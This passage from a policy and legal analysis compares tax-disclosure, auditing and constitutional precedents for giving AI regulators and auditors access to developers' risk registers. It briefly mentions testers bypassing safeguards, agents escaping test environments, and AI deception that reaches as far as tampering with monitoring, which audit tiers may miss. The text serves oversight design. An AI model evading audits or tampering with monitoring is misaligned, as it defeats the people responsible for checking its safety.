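Another part of Canada's disclosure rules has a trigger that does not depend on the accounts. The government can designate types of "notifiable transaction", either because it has found them abusive or because it needs more information to decide whether they are. A taxpayer that enters into one, or into something substantially similar, must report it within 90 days. Advisers and promoters involved must also report it, so the agency can compare their reports with the taxpayer's.

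An AI regulator could likewise designate events that developers must report, such as an outside tester bypassing a major safeguard or an agent leaving its test environment. Developers would have to report these events even if they judged them harmless. The regulator could also require outside testers to file, though some developers might then hire fewer of them. The main weakness is that a regulator can designate only the kinds of problem it has already thought of. It would still need a general category for unforeseen events, and developers would have to judge what belonged there.

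A statute could also set an objective standard. Canada excuses advisers from reporting a notifiable transaction only if they did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that they had to report it. A similar rule could require a developer to list any serious weakness that a reasonably careful firm in its position would have found and recorded. A developer could not then defend itself by deliberately avoiding written records. The regulator would have to prove what careful testing would have revealed, which is hard while testing methods are still changing. The law would also need a workable definition of a known risk.

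The size threshold is easier to adapt. A test based on assets, like Canada's, could miss a small company with a dangerous model, so a better starting point is the amount of computing used in training, as in California's SB 53.

Canada's penalties would need more change. A maximum of C$100,000 per item would do little to deter a large developer, and an AI regulator would have no unpaid tax to collect years later. The EU's fines, based on worldwide turnover, would be more effective. A statute could also borrow the American incentive and reduce the penalty for a fault that the developer had fully disclosed. This might lead cautious firms to list hundreds of trivial faults for protection, so the reduction should depend on the firm ranking its faults honestly and repairing them on time.

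Developers should also face consequences for falsely filing an empty list. Unlike the IRS, an AI regulator should require a signed statement from any developer that claims to have nothing to report. The statement would make a senior person answerable for faults the firm knew about and left out, though it would not reveal faults that nobody had noticed.

The list would be most useful to a regulator that could follow it up. In the EU, the Commission could use Article 91 to ask for the analysis behind a listed weakness, citing the entry as its specific reason. California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no such express power, might learn that a filter had been faulty for two years and still be unable to find out why the firm hadn't fixed it.

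## The case for independent auditors and review bodies

Under independent review, an outside auditor would read a developer's entire register, check it against the developer's systems and report only its conclusions to the state. The auditor might discover, for example, why the developer had left a filter faulty for two years, and no official would have to read the register. Supporters expect this to keep dangerous details out of government files, bring in experts whom regulators cannot hire, and let staff keep writing frankly in the register.

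Companies already accept a similar arrangement in tax. Textron showed Ernst & Young its spreadsheet, and BP Canada prepared its papers for its auditors. Both companies objected only when the tax authority asked to read these documents. But those auditors had a different job from the one proposed for AI auditors. Ernst & Young checked whether Textron's reserve was large enough for investors to trust its accounts, while the IRS still did its own audit of Textron's taxes. An AI auditor would do part of the regulator's work, so the state would depend much more on the auditor's honesty and competence.

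### Why an auditor instead of an official

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for private auditors. It calls for outside experts to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge their practices against the law, industry standards and the developers' own policies. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in whether private auditing is adopted.

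The best argument for independent auditors is their expertise. Most governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest models, partly because private firms pay more. The EU's AI Office, with 40 people working on AI safety, would have trouble reading every developer's register closely. An auditor with several clients could also recognise a fault it had already seen at another developer. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors would spread power over AI among more institutions and make politically motivated investigations less likely.

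The argument from secrecy is weaker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read sensitive material on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and that a developer could divide an audit so that no single team sees everything. Companies use similar "clean teams" when they examine each other's books before a merger. These precautions would work just as well for government inspectors, so they support on-site reading by either group. Unlike an official, a private auditor could also have a competing developer as a client and pass secrets to it.

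Staff may write more candidly in a risk register if an auditor reads it, because an auditor cannot fine anyone. The auditor would keep their doubts private, but if it concluded that the developer had broken the law and reported this, the authorities could still act.

An auditor would also have leverage that AI regulation has so far lacked. In *Arthur Young*, the Supreme Court relied on the auditor's power to withhold a clean opinion from a company that hid its doubtful tax positions. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to assume the worst about anything a developer refuses to show them without a good reason.

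### How much the auditor would read

Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors to have access to internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, which together would cover most of a risk register. Auditors would also interview staff and test models without their safeguards to see how bad a failure could be.

Proponents want audits to cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one system and still be wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might find that a developer's main product is well controlled but never look at an internal model with fewer restrictions. A company might also protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed to thieves. A regulator that read only the register entries about the main product would make the same mistake.

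The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, some internal information about it and the company's written assurances | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
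| AAL-2, moderate | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents and samples of logs, with interviews across several teams | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
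| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all the company's computing, checked by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 with enough investment. They described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

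At AAL-2, an auditor could easily read a register, but it would have much more difficulty establishing that nothing is missing. An auditor at this level assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it. It could catch a careless omission by comparing the register with logs and interviews, which a regulator with only the register could not do. To find a model that the developer had deliberately left out, the auditor would need something closer to AAL-3, where it could compare the company's use of computing power with its declared training runs.

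The paper also proposes giving the state more access than the strictest supporters of independent review would. The company's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full audit report. The public would see a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

### What current assessments lack

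Outside assessment of frontier AI had large gaps in December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it. Most evaluators had the same access to models as an ordinary customer. Developers' reports often left out how evaluators had tested a model, and sometimes did not name them. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts that differed between developers, and they relied on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

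Most assessments examined what models could do much more closely than how companies made decisions about risk. Evaluators therefore had little practice in judging whether a company had good reasons to accept a known risk, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants an auditor to read the register. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at AAL-1. METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026 went deeper, but only because the developers had volunteered.

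### Illinois and its compulsory audits

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. In other respects its law closely resembles those of California and New York, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. A developer qualifies as large if it exceeds the computing and revenue thresholds used in California's SB 53. Smaller frontier developers don't need an audit but must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

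The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read materials on its premises and can forbid notes and copies.

The Act does not mention a risk register, but an auditor would have a good argument for seeing one. The audit must determine whether the developer followed its own safety framework, and the register would show what the developer found when applying it. The same part of the Act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check a public statement that a safeguard works, the auditor needs to see the developer's own records on that safeguard.

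The auditor would have a weaker claim to entries on smaller risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could refuse to show an entry unrelated to such a risk, unless its own framework covered it. A vague framework would also make the audit less demanding, because the auditor would have few specific promises to check.

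The auditor must report any material departures from the Act's requirements, with the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can.

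The state could receive less than the auditor's full conclusions because the developer redacts the report first. If the auditor finds that a biological weapons filter has failed and the developer knew, the developer could argue that public safety requires it to delete the details. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests in case the state holds them, but it gave the state no express right to demand them. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A simple improvement would be to send the authorities the unredacted conclusions in confidence and let the developer redact only the public copy.

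### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. One, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state has recognised as competent to assess AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these organisations by January 2028. It must also set procedures for removing the designation that consider factors such as conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. The organisations may charge the developers they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. They have no right to see anything a developer prefers to keep private. Their annual reports to the state cover their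 own methods, governance and funding, but not their findings on each developer.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can treat an audit that followed the state's recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might then prefer an auditor that asks few questions, so the value of these audits depends heavily on how strictly the state enforces its criteria.

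The companion law, AB 1405, applies to audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. According to the legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out these audits. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case for enforcement. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban during the audit.

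CIO Dive notes that companies could seek independent tests of their AI before the governor signed the two laws. The laws may give buyers and courts better information about which auditors to trust, but they do not help an auditor whom a developer turns away.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the US securities regulator, to lead a new "Super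 Intelligence Force".

The accord cannot give an auditor a legal right to read a register. It is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audits, because it is voluntary. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act only if the federal text requires equally strict independent audits.

Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could ask about a register entry on the day someone wrote it, and would probably notice if staff stopped writing entries. But evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff may become reluctant to criticise them, and a developer that dislikes the criticism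 can end a voluntary arrangement.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | What the outsider can read | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Yes, if large | Whatever is reasonably necessary to check compliance | A report that the developer has redacted |
| California's SB 813 | No | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A yearly account of the auditor's methods and funding |
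| White House accord | No | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing it can legally enforce |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing by right |

### Inspecting the auditors

If the state sees only an auditor's conclusions, it needs a way to check whether the auditor did the work properly. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies publicly traded in the United States.

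Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then the large audit firms had mostly checked one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean result about a month after Enron went bankrupt. Andersen also had a strong financial reason to keep Enron happy, since Enron paid it $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services in 2000.

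The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation supervised by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It gets most of its money from a levy on public companies, so it does not have to please the auditors it inspects. Audit firms must register with it and give its inspectors their working papers. The inspectors choose which audits to review and question the staff who did them. They can read what an auditor wrote about a client's uncertain tax positions, but they judge the auditor's work rather than audit the client again.

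When PCAOB inspectors collect an audit firm's papers, Sarbanes–Oxley protects those papers from disclosure in lawsuits. It also lists the authorities with which the PCAOB may share them, and the IRS is not on the list. The PCAOB can therefore learn of a company's doubts about its tax without passing them to the IRS, although the IRS can still summon the papers from the audit firm, as it did in *Arthur Young*. An AI law could copy this separation. Inspectors could read an auditor's notes on the register to check the audit, while the agency that fines developers would need its own grounds to request them.

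The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the client. It keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within that time. The wait can be much longer. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms from its 2007 inspection of Deloitte, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms.

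A confidential period for repairs would suit AI well, but 12 months is far too long to leave a dangerous fault in a safeguard, so the deadline would have to depend on how serious the fault is. Leaving out the client's name would also protect very little. It can hide one company among the thousands whose audits the PCAOB oversees, but readers could easily guess which of a handful of frontier developers a report described.

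Inspectors can also leak confidential information. Between 2015 and 2017, people with ties to the PCAOB, including former staff whom the audit firm KPMG had hired, gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. AI has a much smaller pool of experts, who already move between developers, evaluators and government. California's decision not to require a 12-month gap between such jobs therefore looks risky, though Brundage and colleagues worry that long gaps could leave too few qualified auditors.

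The PCAOB's position has also become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's procedural rules kept that provision out of the final law. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July after the SEC's chairman asked her to resign. A similar body for AI could face the same political pressure, especially if it criticised companies that the government wanted to promote. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint its board members, so that no single government could control it.

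### A panel for contested judgements

Inspectors can tell whether an auditor followed its procedures, but some entries in a risk register raise questions that no procedure can settle. In the hypothetical entry on the biological weapons filter, for example, two evaluators disagreed about the danger. An auditor could confirm that both recorded their views and still not know whether the developer should have released the model.

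Britain uses a panel for a similar question in tax. The Finance Act 2013 introduced a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) against tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Before HMRC applies the rule to a taxpayer, it normally has to refer the case to the GAAR Advisory Panel, whose members are experts from outside HMRC. Three members read both sides' arguments and give an opinion. HMRC can apply the rule even if the members disagree, but a court hearing the case must take their opinion into account. The panel publishes its opinions without naming the taxpayer. In its first opinion, in 2017, it found against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion.

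The panel has a much narrower job than the PCAOB. Once HMRC identifies a suspicious arrangement, the panel reads the papers on that case and judges whether the taxpayer behaved reasonably. It never searches a company's files, so a similar panel for AI would not discover a fault that everyone else had missed.

An AI panel could give an opinion on whether a reasonable developer would have accepted a particular risk, or treated a near miss as too minor to report. It would need only the relevant register entries and their supporting evidence. Auditors could refer cases to it when they disagreed with a developer, so the regulator would not have to read the register to start the process. The panel's main difficulty would be deciding what counts as reasonable. The GAAR panel can compare an arrangement with established tax practice, but developers have had only a few years to establish any practice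 for accepting catastrophic risks.

### Can auditing start before the standards exist?

AI auditing does not yet have the detailed standards that financial auditors apply, or a large profession to train and license its auditors. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI audits that were specific enough to use. Without such criteria, two auditors could read the same register and reach opposite conclusions, even if neither had made a clear mistake.

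Auditors' dependence on clients' fees is a problem in accounting, and it would be worse in AI. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. Accounting rules treat a client that provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit with so few frontier developers, and they want an alternative to payment by the client. A public levy like the one that funds the PCAOB could pay for audits as well as inspections.

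Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, accept that the profession of auditing AI developers does not exist yet. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules but lack experience with frontier models, while many specialist evaluators have research ties to the developers they would examine. Malackowski and Malackowski do not see this as a flaw in the law, arguing that measurement has usually come first and a profession has grown up around it.

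Their main example is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. The Chicago Board of Trade had earlier created standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. Both efforts began before there was a mature profession to do the work. The people making this argument co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if others agreed with them, but the history does support starting early.

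The historical precedents give less support to relying on the first AI auditors. After an electrical fire, investigators could tell fairly quickly which products had failed, and a grain buyer could look at the grain. AI auditors will have few catastrophes to learn from, if all goes well, and may not find out for years that they were wrong to call a risk acceptable. Malackowski and Malackowski also cite the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which helped to build the modern audit profession. But Congress did not create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board until almost 70 years later, after Enron's auditor had failed.

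Early audits could still help to produce standards if somebody compares them. Illinois requires each auditor to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so it should be clear after a year or two which auditors read the risk register and which read only a summary. Their working papers would show much more, including why one auditor accepted a risk that another criticised. But Illinois has given nobody an express right to collect those papers, and California's register of auditors may not open until a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

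## Constitutional rights and legal privilege

Even if a statute clearly authorised a regulator to demand a risk register, a developer could ask a court to block the demand. In the United States, its best argument would be that the government cannot force it to write opinions about danger. That argument is much weaker if the register already exists. Legal privilege could protect some of its lawyers' advice about the risks, but probably not the engineers' entries. Objections about searches, self-incrimination and trade secrets would mostly affect how the regulator gets the register rather than whether it can get it.

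### A judge before a penalty

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city ordinance that made them record guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down 5–4 because it gave owners no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they faced punishment.

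*Patel* does not require officials to suspect wrongdoing before they demand records. The Court suggested that the police could use an administrative subpoena, which they can issue without evidence of a crime, and leave it to the owner to object. An officer who feared tampering could guard the records until a judge decided. An AI regulator's demand that met the tests in *Morton Salt* and *Powell* would therefore probably satisfy *Patel*, as long as the developer could go to court before facing any penalty.

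A statute that let inspectors arrive unannounced and fine a developer on the spot for refusing to open its register would probably violate the Fourth Amendment. Courts allow such inspections in "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than any of them. A statute could avoid the problem by giving the developer a few days to object, provided it keeps an unaltered copy of the register in the meantime.

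### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves, but American companies have no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two companies from Randy Braswell, their president and owner. He argued that handing them over would amount to testifying against himself. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he held the records on the companies' behalf and had to produce them. Prosecutors could use the contents against him, but could not tell a jury that he had produced them.

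A developer could not withhold its register on the ground that an entry might show it had broken the law. The employee who wrote the entry could still refuse to answer questions that might expose them to prosecution, and an executive asked to sign a statement that the firm had nothing to report could refuse to sign for the same reason. Courts expect the company to find someone else who can answer for it in such cases. A statute should therefore put the duty on the company and let it choose who signs.

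EU law gives companies a narrow protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission, investigating a suspected plastics cartel, ordered the French chemicals company Orkem to answer its questions. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, including documents that would help to prove an infringement, but could not make Orkem admit the infringement, which the Commission had to prove. The Court struck out questions that in effect asked Orkem to say how it had helped to fix prices and share out sales. In 2006, in a case about the graphite producer SGL Carbon, the Court confirmed that companies must hand over existing documents even if they are incriminating.

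A court would probably start from these competition cases if a developer resisted a request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The Commission could ask for the register's entry on a faulty filter and for the date the firm learned of the fault. It probably could not order the firm to explain why its response fell short of its legal duty to reduce the risk. But if the firm had already written such an admission in its yearly self-assessment under the Code of Practice, the Commission could ask for the self-assessment because it would be an existing document.

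In Europe, a developer might do better to challenge the reasons given for the request. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for answers to a long questionnaire because it described the suspected infringement too vaguely. The ruling may carry over only in part, since Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to state a purpose, not a suspicion. But the Commission would still risk annulment if it demanded a whole register and gave no purpose beyond "assessing compliance".

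### When a duty to report becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment protects American companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak. A law that makes them disclose something has to pass one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Test | What it covers | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
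| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass. |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* review, after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertisements | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

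The leading case on compulsory risk assessments concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which has much in common with a register requirement. Before launching an online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write an assessment of the risks to them. It had to consider eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content or contacts and whether the algorithms could harm them. It then had to write a plan, with dates, to reduce the risks it had found. The state's Attorney General could obtain a list of a firm's assessments, or the assessments themselves, by written request.

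NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued in December 2022, and a trial judge suspended the whole Act. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Judge Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, kept the risk-assessment duty suspended because the duty probably violated the First Amendment. The court told the trial judge to reconsider most of the rest.

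California argued that the assessments were confidential and that firms were not sending a message to anyone. Smith answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads what a firm is required to write. He cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision that stopped California from collecting lists of charities' major donors. This part of the ruling matters most for AI, because a regulator cannot avoid a free speech challenge by keeping firms' risk registers secret.

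Smith then objected to what the firms had to write about. To estimate the chance that a child would see harmful material, a firm first had to decide what was harmful. In one of the state's own examples, a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the service starts to show more material on the subject. The firm would have to decide which of that material was bad for children, and then act to keep it from them. Smith concluded that the state was using private firms as censors.

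The assessments did not count as commercial speech either. They were not advertisements, they dealt with contested public issues, and firms had no clear economic motive to produce them. The duty to write them therefore faced strict scrutiny, which it failed because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, teaching parents and children to use them, or enforcing existing criminal laws.

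The ruling leaves more room for AI regulation than the result suggests. According to Smith, a duty to measure certain types of risk and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem", but this one did because the risk was exposure to speech the state disliked. He contrasted it with California's privacy rules, which make some large businesses count and report requests to delete or correct personal data. He also left open whether a narrower assessment, limited to matters like how a service collects children's sensitive data, would survive.

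Many register entries have little to do with speech. Assessing whether an agent could escape its test environment, or whether a thief could copy a model's weights, does not require the firm to judge anyone's ideas. An entry on extremist or misleading answers would come much closer to the California law. The filter for questions about biological weapons falls in between, because it blocks information, though that information could help someone commit mass murder. A statute that covered only severe physical harms and major cyberattacks would therefore be easier to defend than one that also covered misinformation.

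When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court lifted the injunction against the Act as a whole (Smith, 2026, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*). The risk-assessment duty was not part of this appeal and remained suspended. The court also kept the Act's limits on using children's data suspended, this time because they were too vague. One limit barred uses that a business knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. A law that penalized developers for failing to file every "serious weakness" could meet the same objection unless it defined the term.

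### Social media reports and climate risk

A few weeks after the first NetChoice ruling, the Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which X, formerly Twitter, challenged another California law. The law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it made companies take positions on controversial political subjects. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court had suggested a state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

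Most AI risks are less politically charged than hate speech, but companies have won similar arguments about scientific disputes. Courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A developer could likewise use its own register to argue that a danger was controversial if two of its evaluators disagreed about whether a model's answers would help a novice build a weapon.

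The most worrying ruling for AI risk reports came on 9 November 2026, in a case about climate disclosure. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups had challenged two California laws from 2023 (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). One required companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other required companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

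A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit split the disclosures into three, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026):

- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about their own business that matter to investors.
- California probably cannot make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers, because these concern the conduct of independent third parties.
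- California probably cannot require the climate-risk reports, because they force companies to make subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue.

The ruling is preliminary, and the business groups or the state could ask for a rehearing or Supreme Court review. But nearly every assessment in an AI risk register is a subjective, forward-looking judgement. A developer would argue that estimating the chance of a catastrophe is no different from estimating the cost of future floods. It could add that a forecast of what terrorists or hackers might do with its model concerns third parties. California could reply that the danger comes from the developer's own product, and that catastrophic AI risk is not yet as partisan an issue as climate change. The second reply may weaken as AI becomes a bigger political issue.

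### The first test for AI transparency laws

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, brought the main test case on AI disclosure so far. It challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish high-level summaries of their training data. The law asks for the general sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or data that another AI system generated. It says nothing about risk.

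In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for central California, refused to suspend AB 2013. He thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech because they would help the public compare AI models on the market. He leaned towards seeing them as factual and uncontroversial, but did not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertisements. He instead applied intermediate scrutiny and found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

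xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in support of greater transparency about AI. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their decisions, though, and the climate ruling upheld only part of those laws.

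A victory for California would give only limited support to a statutory list of AI risks. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them. A confidential list of weak safeguards would not help customers choose a model, so a court might refuse to treat it as commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. Publishing the list would strengthen the argument that it is commercial speech, but would also give it to attackers. The state could better defend the list by arguing that it has a compelling interest in preventing mass casualties and that confidential filing limits the burden on firms. Smith accepted that confidentiality could count in a law's favour under strict scrutiny, but did not find it enough to uphold the children's assessments.

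### Writing an opinion and handing one over

In both the NetChoice and climate-risk cases, the court objected to laws that made firms form and write opinions. A regulator that asks for an existing register does not tell the firm what to write about or what to say. Courts routinely enforce subpoenas for company records without treating them as compelled speech, and few investigations could proceed otherwise.

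The First Amendment can still protect documents that already exist. In the 2021 donor case, the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting copies of donor lists that charities had already prepared for the IRS, because disclosure might deter people from supporting unpopular causes. A developer would struggle to rely on that decision, since a list of faults in an AI model does not reveal anyone's political associations.

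The table applies these rulings to the invented biological filter and to one other kind of AI risk.

| What the state demands | Closest ruling | Strength of the speech objection |
|---|---|---|
| A report that testers got 9 of 60 requests past the filter | Companies' own emissions | Weak |
| The existing register entry, including the firm's risk score | Ordinary demands for company records | Weak |
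| A new estimate of how much the answers would help a novice | Climate-risk reports | Serious |
| A new assessment of the model's extremist or misleading answers | *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* | Strong |

General inspection is therefore the easiest form of access to defend against a free speech challenge, but regulators can inspect only what the firm has written down. Requiring the firm to write a detailed assessment would fill that gap but create a First Amendment problem. *Morton Salt* does not settle that problem in the government's favour, because the salt companies did not raise a First Amendment objection.

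A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring firms to record test results, the dates of failures, the safeguards affected and the repairs, but letting them decide how to rate each risk. The regulator could then inspect any ratings the firm chose to write. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect disclosures to the firm's products, and not to make firms adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Their advice is about public disclosure but also suits confidential filings.

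A law would also be easier to defend in court if it regulated what developers do. The children's assessments were vulnerable to challenge partly because the duty to write them mainly regulated speech. If a statute required developers to test their safeguards and fix serious faults before releasing a model, the state could argue that the records were incidental to a safety rule, like a factory's inspection log. That argument would be less convincing for California's SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report. The EU AI Act does impose duties to assess and reduce risk, and EU law has no equally demanding rule against compelled commercial reports.

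### Trade secrets

A register may contain valuable secrets, such as how a developer monitors its agents or which attacks its filter can detect. Trade-secret law does not give the developer a general right to keep these secrets from a regulator. The developer can argue that the Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that health and safety data on pesticides could be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising to keep them secret. But a company that submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure had no claim to compensation.

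The Fifth Amendment argument for protecting trade secrets is much stronger against publication than against a confidential filing. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's claim that AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data, violated the Fifth Amendment by compelling it to reveal trade secrets. The claim failed in March 2026 because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The judge accepted that datasets might in theory be trade secrets. A developer that objected to filing its risk register would similarly have to identify particular entries and explain what made them valuable.

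### Can lawyers shield the register?

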